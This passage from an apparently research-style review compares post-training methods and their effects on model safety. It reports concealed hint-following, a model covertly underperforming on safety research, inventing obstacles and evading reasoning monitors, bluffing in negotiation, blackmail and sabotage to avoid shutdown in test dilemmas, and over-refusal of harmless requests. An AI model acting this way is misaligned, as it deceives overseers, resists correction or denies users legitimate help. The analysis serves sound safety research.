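DPO raised the concealment rate among answers that followed the hint, but it hardly changed how often the model followed a hint in secret. Open hint-following fell from about 11% of answers to 6%. The concealment rate could therefore have risen because the model openly followed hints less often, even if it was no more secretive in the rest of its answers. The transcripts also suggest some change in manner. The SFT model often wrote that its own answer conflicted with the planted one and that it would go with the planted one. After DPO, the model was more likely to construct a new argument for the planted answer and present it as its own reasoning.

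"Concealed" is also too strong a word for many of these answers. After DPO, 57% of the answers counted as concealed still mentioned the planted metadata in their reasoning, and after RLVR 76% did. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that mentions of being tested fell at the same DPO stage, so this training may reduce several kinds of comment about the prompt. Neither study separates the effect of the DPO loss from the effect of the answers used in training.

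*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a more serious kind of concealment, in which the frontier model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI staff also saw Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which would mislead anyone evaluating the work.

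The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The lower performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened these doubts, or taught the model to act on existing doubts without mentioning them. A particular reward could also be responsible, since this stage of training combines many tasks.

Monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI had already found, in its safety overview for the launch of Astra, that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning when instructed to. It nevertheless judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

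### Self-play in negotiation

Two studies of self-play used the same bargaining game, Deal or No Deal, and came to opposite conclusions about deception. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues introduced the game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) and trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. The imitator was too willing to compromise. They then trained it with REINFORCE to win more points against a frozen copy of itself, with regular updates on the human data to keep its language intelligible. The new agent beat the imitator 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to humans 4.3 to 5.0.

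Lewis and colleagues found that agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. People in the training data were generally honest, so a model that only imitated them would rarely do this, but optimising for points could make it worthwhile. Some agents also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation and choosing the message with the best expected score. This planning can favour deceptive messages without changing the model's weights, so deception in these agents need not have come from self-play training.

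Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, instead found that self-play made GPT-3.5 more consistent. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average scores. After ten rounds, the share of inconsistent messages had fallen from 27% to 6% in the original game, and from 24% to 4% in a cooperative version where both players receive the combined score. GPT-4 labelled which messages were inconsistent, and it agreed with the researchers on 92 of 100 messages.

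An inconsistent message could be a lie about an item's value, a proposal that was impossible with the available items, or a proposal that contradicted what the players had just agreed. Only the first is deception, and the other two may be errors. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games and often invented items. The average score was 0.4, so any game in which a player earned a point was above average, and the first round of training mainly selected conversations that ended in a deal. The fall from 27% to 6% could therefore come largely from fewer mistakes.

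The measure would also miss much of what Lewis and colleagues described, because an agent can argue hard for a hat it doesn't want without stating a false value for it. Both findings could then be true, because self-play could remove errors that prevent a deal while agents that seek points still learn to bluff about what they want.

The training objectives also differed. Liao and colleagues used self-play only to generate conversations, then trained the model by imitation to copy every message in the successful games, including any lies. REINFORCE raises or lowers the probability of messages according to the points they lead to. Neither study used SPIN. Self-play for safety training, covered in the next section, has a different aim.

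Liao and colleagues also tried a strictly competitive version, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the incentive to deceive should be strongest. The models learned to reach valid agreements with copies of themselves but did not improve against GPT-4. Even the best model routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

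## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

A model that refuses every request never gives harmful help, so testing only on harmful requests cannot show whether safety training worked. Refusal calibration depends on both the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, mostly affects requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Many safety scores, including the attack success rates in the six-objective comparison, cover only harmful requests.

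### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a refusal rate might change. Suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it seems and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. Training could move the curves farther apart, so that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better, or it could move only the threshold.

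Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ the share of harmless requests refused, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The discriminability $d'$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, and the criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A negative $c$ means the model leans toward refusing.

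For example, one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Since $z(0.95)$ is 1.645 and $z(0.20)$ is −0.842, its $d'$ is 2.49 and its $c$ is −0.40. A second model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives the same $d'$ but a $c$ of +0.40. Both have a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered) of 87.5%. The first model would score much better on a benchmark of only harmful requests, with 5% unsafe answers against the second model's 20%, although both distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones equally well.

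The better model for a developer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common harmful requests are. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the first model answers 5 harmful requests and refuses 19,980 harmless ones, while the second answers 20 and refuses 4,995.

Balanced accuracy cannot replace $d'$, because it changes when only the threshold moves. If the first model's threshold $c$ fell to −1, it would refuse 98.8% of harmful requests and 40.4% of harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy would drop to 79.2%, though $d'$ would stay the same.

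A developer can change a model's threshold for refusing, $c$, without any training. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The average $c$ was 0.55 when the prompt told the model to answer directly and 0.30 when it told the model to refuse unsafe requests, and $c$ was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. More explicit instructions also made models readier to refuse. But average $d'$, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed between 2.35 and 2.41 and varied far more between models than between prompts. A change in $c$ alone is therefore something a system prompt can produce without fine-tuning. A higher $d'$ is better evidence that fine-tuning has improved the model's judgement.

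Successive versions of a model can differ in $d'$ or in $c$. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies these two measures to agents that should sometimes decline to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while $d'$ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32). From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, $d'$ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, and $c$ also moved toward acting.

Both measures depend on the requests and on what counts as a refusal. Harder requests lower $d'$, so models must be compared on the same set. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, while many attack benchmarks count any harmless response as a success for the model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, of which only 40% were genuine refusals.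 In about half, the model had objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

### Refusal across the stages of OLMo 3

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer was unsafe. The last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the benchmark's own judge counted as fulfilled. All figures are percentages.

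| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |

SFT brought most of the improvement, and DPO undid a little of it in both branches. The tests differ on whether reinforcement learning then reversed that loss in the Instruct model. The rate fell on SORRY-Bench, rose slightly on AILuminate and hardly changed under the benchmark's own judge. The SORRY-Bench differences are also small, since 3.0%, 5.3% and 3.9% are 13, 23 and 17 of 436 requests. When Latif and colleagues reran the SFT checkpoint with the same settings, it scored 3.9%, the same as the final model. The rise on AILuminate, from 4.8% to 9.8%,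 is too large for that kind of noise to explain.

The evaluation of these checkpoints included no harmless requests, so the rise in unsafe answers at DPO could mean that the model became worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer everything. If the SFT model refused 10% of harmless requests, and DPO only raised the threshold for refusing by enough to increase unsafe answers from 3.0% to 5.3%, over-refusal would fall to about 6%, a trade-off some developers would welcome.

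The released stages don't isolate the effect of the objective here either, because the amount of safety data also changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Instruct recipe, lists 10,957 examples from the safety dataset CoCoNot in the SFT mix and 2,203 in the DPO mix. The model also gave far more unsafe answers before SFT than before DPO, so SFT had more room to reduce them.

Two further comparisons within OLMo 3 keep the type of objective the same. The Instruct model's SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, and this second round of imitation, on other data, lowered the SORRY-Bench rate from 8.9% to 3.0%, a bigger change than either branch showed at the DPO stage. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, vary even more. Their rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general chat, compared with 39.0%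 for the base model. The prompts and rewards evidently mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

During DPO, OLMo 3 also did not simply learn the difference between the models that wrote its chosen and rejected answers. Many of the rejected answers in its preference data come from Qwen3 0.6B. The same audit found that, without reasoning, this model gave unsafe answers to 47.1% of harmful requests, compared with 18.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The chosen answers come from a still larger version, which Latif and colleagues did not test. If that version is at least as safe as the 8-billion-parameter one, the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers should have lowered OLMo 3's unsafe rate, but the rate rose.

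The gap between the final Think and Instruct models (7.6% against 3.9%) may come partly from the Think model's written reasoning before it answers. Users can switch written reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase was not statistically significant.

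### Reinforcement learning and imitation for reasoning models

To make reasoning models safer, developers often fine-tune them on examples in which a model reasons about a harmful request and then refuses it. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The SFT models imitated answers from STAR-1, a safety dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning models wrote their own answers to STAR-1's prompts, and a public reward model scored them.

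The table shows the percentage of risky requests refused on AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. It also shows percentage accuracy on two reasoning tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics). Contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO) is a preference method that uses pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning.

| Training | R1-Distill 7B: AIR-Bench | R1-Distill 7B: GPQA | R1-Distill 7B: AIME | Qwen3 8B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B: GPQA | Qwen3 8B: AIME |
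|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 66 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41 | 46.5 | 39.6 | 43 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 41 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 55 | 53.5 | 68.3 |

With STAR-1, both models refused 7 percentage points more often after reinforcement learning than after SFT. On a second safety test, AttaQ, reinforcement learning's lead was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to reduce reasoning ability and reinforcement learning preserves it. Their figures support this for SafeChain and R2D-R1 but only weakly for STAR-1. With STAR-1, SFT lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 1.7 points and slightly raised its AIME score, while reinforcement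 learning rather than SFT lowered GPQA accuracy on Qwen3.

The choice of SFT dataset mattered more than whether the model was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. Depending on the dataset, the DeepSeek model's refusal rate after SFT ranged from 25% to 59%, and SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3 less safe. The starting model mattered too. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but ended below the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues suggest that the STAR-1 answers, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, suit models distilled from it, and they found that the DeepSeek model assigned the STAR-1 text a higher probability. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own text.

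The two R2D-R1 rows compare CPO and SFT on the same dataset. The DeepSeek model had the same refusal rate with either objective, but Qwen3 refused 12 points more often after CPO than after SFT and kept 8 more points of its AIME score.

SFT and reinforcement learning used the same prompts, but SFT learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and reinforcement learning from the reward model's judgements. One way to control for this difference would be to sample several answers from the starting model, keep those the reward model scored highest and train on them with SFT. A more serious gap is that neither safety test includes harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on AIR-Bench, so these results cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more likely to refuse. The reasoning scores rule out blanket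 refusal, but they would not reveal over-refusal, because mathematics problems do not resemble dangerous requests.

### Self-play and training the defender alone

Self-play safety training rewards models for answering harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to the rewritten version. Each role reasons in private before writing. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker wins when the defender gives harmful help or refuses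 a harmless request.

The paper proves that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every request safely, as judged by the reward model. If some request still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would keep sending it, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. Because the proof uses blanket refusal as the safe option, the theorem doesn't rule out over-refusal. The reward for answering harmless requests has to prevent that.

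The control is a defender trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a fixed set of requests. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on deliberately misleading requests, some harmful and some harmless. The last two columns follow from the first two if every non-harmful answer counts as a refusal.

| Training | Harmful requests given a harmful answer (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
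|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 98.4 | 1.69 | +1.30 |
| Defender alone | 34.5 | 95.2 | 2.06 | +0.63 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 | 2.05 | −0.95 |
| Self-play | 14.0 | 85.2 | 2.13 | −0.02 |
| Defender alone, with SFT | 25.9 | 94.1 | 2.21 | +0.46 |
| Self-play with SFT (full method) | 21.4 | 93.6 | 2.31 | +0.36 |

Training raised $d'$ by similar amounts in every case, but the threshold varied far more. The model trained by self-play without hidden reasoning looked almost perfectly safe on harmful requests, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. It was no better at telling the two apart than the defender trained alone.

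Hidden reasoning alone raised compliance with harmless requests from 0.528 to 0.852. Adding SFT on the original model's own answers raised it to 0.936, though Liu and colleagues credit the whole gain to hidden reasoning. Most of the gain from hidden reasoning came from a change in the threshold for refusing, since the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones ($d'$) rose by only 0.08. Self-play without hidden reasoning caused little over-refusal in the Qwen2.5 models, which still answered 89 to 95% of these harmless requests.

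Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over their safety benchmarks, the full self-play method makes Qwen2.5 14B about 17% more robust than the control, a defender trained alone with the same SFT. On the misleading requests, the full method gave fewer harmful answers than the control in all five models they trained. But by the same calculation, its $d'$ ranged from 0.18 below the control's to 0.15 above it, and its $c$ was lower every time. On this pair of tests, playing against an adapting attacker seems mostly to make the model readier to refuse. These estimates are rough, because $d'$ is sensitive to small errors when nearly all harmless requests get an answer. In a second set of runs on Llama, the full method's compliance was 0.908 instead of 0.936. Self-play also trains on 50% more examples than the control, so some of the difference may come from the amount of training.

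XSTest, a popular test of over-refusal, would not have revealed the problem in Llama. It contains harmless requests with alarming words, and harmful ones for contrast. The model trained by self-play without hidden reasoning answered 98.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 92.4% for the original model and 94.9% for the model trained with the full method. XSTest's requests are short and plain, while the requests on which the model failed resemble those in its training. Showing that a method avoids over-refusal therefore requires testing the model on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones it learned to refuse.

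The SFT was added to keep each model close to its starting version, because reinforcement learning alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5 14B's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play alone, but was 38.1% when self-play was combined with SFT on the model's own answers.

### The same training after different pretraining

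Comparisons of objectives usually assume that two checkpoints with the same scores are equivalent starting points. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens from one kind of source, such as general web text, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. Every copy then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on general preference data.

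After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then lowered refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, averaged over three tests and three training runs. This 8.2-point gap was much larger than the variation between runs. The two branches therefore differed in ways that the tests after SFT did not detect.

The pattern was the same under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained both branches with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Neither the preference data nor the arithmetic reward targeted safety, so the drop in refusals was a side effect in both cases.

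The position of the safety text mattered as much as its presence. DPO lowered refusal of XSTest's harmful requests by 50.7 points when a branch trained on safety text before filtered web text, and by 34.8 points when the order was reversed. The protection also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points at the early checkpoint (on the unfiltered tests) to about 0.5 after 4 trillion tokens. A late window of this size may therefore do little in a fully pretrained model.

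In OLMo 2, the safety text seems to have protected refusal in general rather than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the safety branch kept 11.3 points more refusal than the web branch on toxic requests, but also 13.5 points more on safe or borderline ones. A harmful-content classifier found at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers. The result was better in a second model, Pythia 1B. After DPO, both branches refused about 38% of the safe or borderline requests, but the safety branch refused 69.1% of harmful ones and the web branch 59.0%.

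## Whether a trained persona is stable

A model's persona is the set of dispositions it shows together, which can include flattery, deception and refusal. Developers now shape the persona as a whole, but it is not always stable. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes models' traits as highly fluid. It gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail.

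A persona is stable across rewordings if the model shows the same traits when a tester rephrases a question or changes the answer format. It is stable across a conversation if the traits last for many turns, and across situations if they also appear in tasks unlike the training data. In the notation of the second section, all three kinds of stability concern $D_\theta(R, C)$ with $R$ fixed, and they differ in whether the prompts in $C$ are paraphrases, conversation histories or new tasks.

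A model can have one kind of stability without the others. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring model to be candid about students' mistakes. It might be candid however a student phrases the question, yet give only praise after twenty messages from a discouraged student. Or it might stay candid through the whole lesson but hide a failed test when it works as a coding agent. Stability also doesn't guarantee that the model has the intended trait, since a model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to every personality question is perfectly stable.

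### Steadier answers to personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models whole profiles, using all 32 combinations of high and low traits. They trained the models on personal essays by writers with known Big Five labels. In SFT, the model learned to write the essay that matched a profile. In DPO and ORPO, the rejected answer was an essay by someone with a different profile. The researchers then told each model which profile to adopt and gave it the IPIP-NEO, a standard questionnaire, in three answer formats.

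Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the variance of questionnaire answers by roughly 15 to 33%, and Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes such questionnaires more reliable. They write that variance fell in all five models and with preference training too, but they publish variances only for SFT on four models.

Lower variance is not clearly an improvement here, because it was calculated over the 32 profiles. If that means comparing answers to the same question across profiles, a model that fully adopted each profile might answer 5 for half of them and 1 for the rest, giving a variance of 4, while a model that always answered 3 would have a variance of zero. The three formats gave more similar results after training in three of the four models, which is better evidence of stability. GPT-3.5's variance ranged from 1.52 to 1.81 across formats before training and from 1.23 to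 1.30 after SFT on the essays.

However, the models did not learn the profiles. Random guessing would, on average, match all five traits for one of the 32 profiles. The best score in the main comparison was three profiles, which Gemma 7B reached before any fine-tuning. It matched two after SFT on the essays, and one after DPO or ORPO. Random guessing produces three or more matches about 8% of the time, so even the best score is weak evidence that a model could match profiles better than chance. Nine of the 13 models trained on essays alone matched exactly one profile, as would a model that gave the same answers whichever profile it was told to adopt.

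Single-trait scores can hide this failure. If a model were 70% accurate on each trait and its errors were independent, it would match all five traits for 17% of profiles, or about five of the 32. Rajput and colleagues report single-trait results close to those of earlier studies, yet no fine-tuned model in their main comparison matched more than two profiles. They suspect that free-form essays contain too few cues about personality. In one essay, for example, a student wants to go out but has to follow strict family rules. The student is labeled introverted, but GPT-3.5 judged them extraverted after SFT.

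No objective did better than the others, but the comparison was unequal because DPO and ORPO had more than three times as many training examples as SFT and used adapters on more of the network, in 4-bit precision. Each configuration ran once.

*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, had more success with clearer training text. The researchers generated 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker's reply shows a high or low level of a single trait. They trained Llama 3 models on these with SFT, or with DPO using the opposite level as the rejected answer. The table shows the gap between the high and low versions' scores on the IPIP-NEO and the shorter Big Five Inventory (BFI), averaged over the five traits. Both tests use a scale from 1 to 5, so the largest possible gap is 4.

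| Method | BFI, 8B | BFI, 70B | IPIP-NEO, 8B | IPIP-NEO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| SFT | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues found no substantial difference between SFT and DPO. Neither did much better than prompting the original model with the trait and its level, and the prompts for the trained models included this instruction too. Much of the score may therefore measure how well a model follows the instruction. The Dark Triad scores in the six-objective comparison also come from a questionnaire, so they too need supporting evidence from how the models behave in other settings.

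SFT and DPO did differ in their effects outside the questionnaires. The original 70B model scored 59.8% on mathematics. The version trained for high neuroticism scored 59.4% with SFT but only 22.1% with DPO. The DPO version trained for low neuroticism scored 62.5%, so the drop was not a general effect of DPO. The original model also scored only 29.1% when prompted to be highly neurotic. It seems that the high-neuroticism DPO model, like the prompted one, expressed the trait while doing mathematics, whereas the SFT model expressed it only in conversation. If so, the objective affected how widely the trait spread, even though the trait scores were nearly equal.

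### Character training without a prompt

Character training aims to make a persona the model's default, so that the model adopts it without being prompted to. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it but have not published full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

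Each persona had a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its context, and the student model answered the same prompts without it. The first stage used DPO to raise the probability the student assigned to GLM's answers relative to its own. The loss also included a small imitation term and a KL penalty, so training did not rely only on the contrast between the two models' answers.

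The second stage, called introspection, used SFT to train the student on text it had written after the first stage. The student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides. This training was meant to teach details of the persona that the constitution leaves out.

To test the result without a questionnaire, Maiya and colleagues had the model choose between two traits from a list of about 150 and reply to a user in that manner without naming its choice. A judge model identified the trait. From 25,000 such choices they calculated Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the probability that trait $a$ beats trait $b$ is

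$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, so models that started with different characters had converged on similar preferences. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour.

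In the next test, the models were told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted from each answer which of the 11 personas the model had. Its accuracy was highest, on average, for the fully trained models. Models given their persona through a system prompt often returned to the ordinary assistant's voice. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

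The comparison with prompting is somewhat one-sided, because a prompted model that drops its persona on request is following instructions. Its doing so is weak evidence of how steadily it would keep the persona with a cooperative user. The classifier may also recognise a persona by its phrasing alone. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its sarcastic, casual and poetic versions all declined to help, each in its own style. Keeping that style under pressure is a kind of stability, but it does not show that the model would keep a set of values.

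A third test was closer to a real conversation. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) on these second replies.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
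| DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A single out-of-character reply pulled many of the models trained only with DPO back toward the ordinary assistant persona. Adding a second stage of training, introspection, prevented most of this, but its imitation objective may not be the reason. The stage also added 12,000 transcripts written by the model itself, including some long conversations in which every turn was in character. Training with DPO on conversations of the same length would help show whether the objective or the data made the difference.

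Stability over two turns is also weak evidence of stability over fifty. If a model had a 2% chance of losing its persona at each reply and never regained it, it would have a 96% chance of still being in character after two replies, but only a 36% chance after fifty. Real drift could be faster, because the "Tell me more" test suggests that each reply in the wrong voice makes another more likely. To compare objectives on this kind of stability, researchers would need to train models on the same persona with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, run the same long conversations with each, and score every turn.

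Maiya and colleagues also report that character training made answers more coherent. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, preferred the fully trained models' answers to those of steered models 78 to 94% of the time, and to those of DPO-only models 75 to 88% of the time. It preferred them to prompted models' answers about 90% of the time for Llama and Qwen but 56.5% of the time for Gemma, a difference from an even split that could be noise. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the chosen answers for the DPO stage, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own.

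They found little loss of general capability except in the malicious persona, whose constitution asks for subtly misleading advice. But in their results, Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell, from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both falls are about four times their standard error.

### A reward model in place of DPO

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning would produce a deeper persona, and the evidence here is one blogger's experiment. In a post also titled *Open Character Training*, mo repeated the paper's procedure with a sycophantic persona, then tried a version of RLHF on Llama 3.1 8B that began with imitation of the chosen answers.

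Reinforcement learning changed the model's trait preferences the most. Their rank correlation with the original model's preferences was 0.14, compared with 0.42 after DPO and introspection. But the answers became short and repetitive, often opening with the same phrase, and the entropy of the model's output (a measure of its variety) fell by 43%. When mo skipped the imitation step and strengthened the KL penalty, both these quirks and the sycophancy disappeared.

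mo concludes that the reward model had become a classifier of style. That is plausible, because a larger model wrote every chosen answer and the student wrote every rejected one. The reward model could separate them by authorship without detecting sycophancy at all. Blank and colleagues identified the same weakness in Olmo 3's preference pairs, and the original DPO stage shares it. If one model wrote both answers, with and without the constitution, the persona would be the main difference between them.

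The correlations are rough because mo used 2,000 choices among 144 traits, so each trait appeared about 28 times, compared with more than 300 times in the original study. Noise alone would lower the correlation between two rankings, and measuring the untrained model twice would show how much it does.

The post also compares model sizes. After DPO and introspection, the 8B model took on the flattering tone and agreed with a user who believed the Earth is flat. Llama 3.3 70B also took on the tone, praising the user's curiosity, but kept to the facts.

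### Changing the text and keeping the objective

The strongest evidence that training content shapes character comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It uses fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then trained the model on different texts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

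| Training text | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19 |

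In every example in the second row, the assistant declined a temptation much like those in the test, but the rate fell by only seven points. For the next row, the researchers generated answers under system prompts that encouraged reflection on ethics, then removed those prompts before training. These answers described the same kind of conduct but also explained it.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. This data resembled the tests much less, but it had the same effect as a dataset 28 times its size. Its success depended on a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, training on the advice was hardly better than no training.

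Training on near-copies of the test improved the score more than the persona. It did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Its good conduct was stable across variants of one scenario but less stable across different situations.

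A persona can even depend on the model's name. In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. To counter this, they trained a base model on invented documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, before ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The model and the persona remained partly separate, since even Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself.

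The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller model. This is evidence of persistence, but the test was mild because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model trained in environments that reward cheating.

These experiments show that the content of the training data can have a large effect even when the objective stays the same. But nearly all of them used SFT or a similar next-token loss, so they do not show that the objective matters little. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they give no figures. Comparing plain and reasoned answers under both SFT and DPO would show whether the 12-point advantage of reasoned answers depends on training by imitation.

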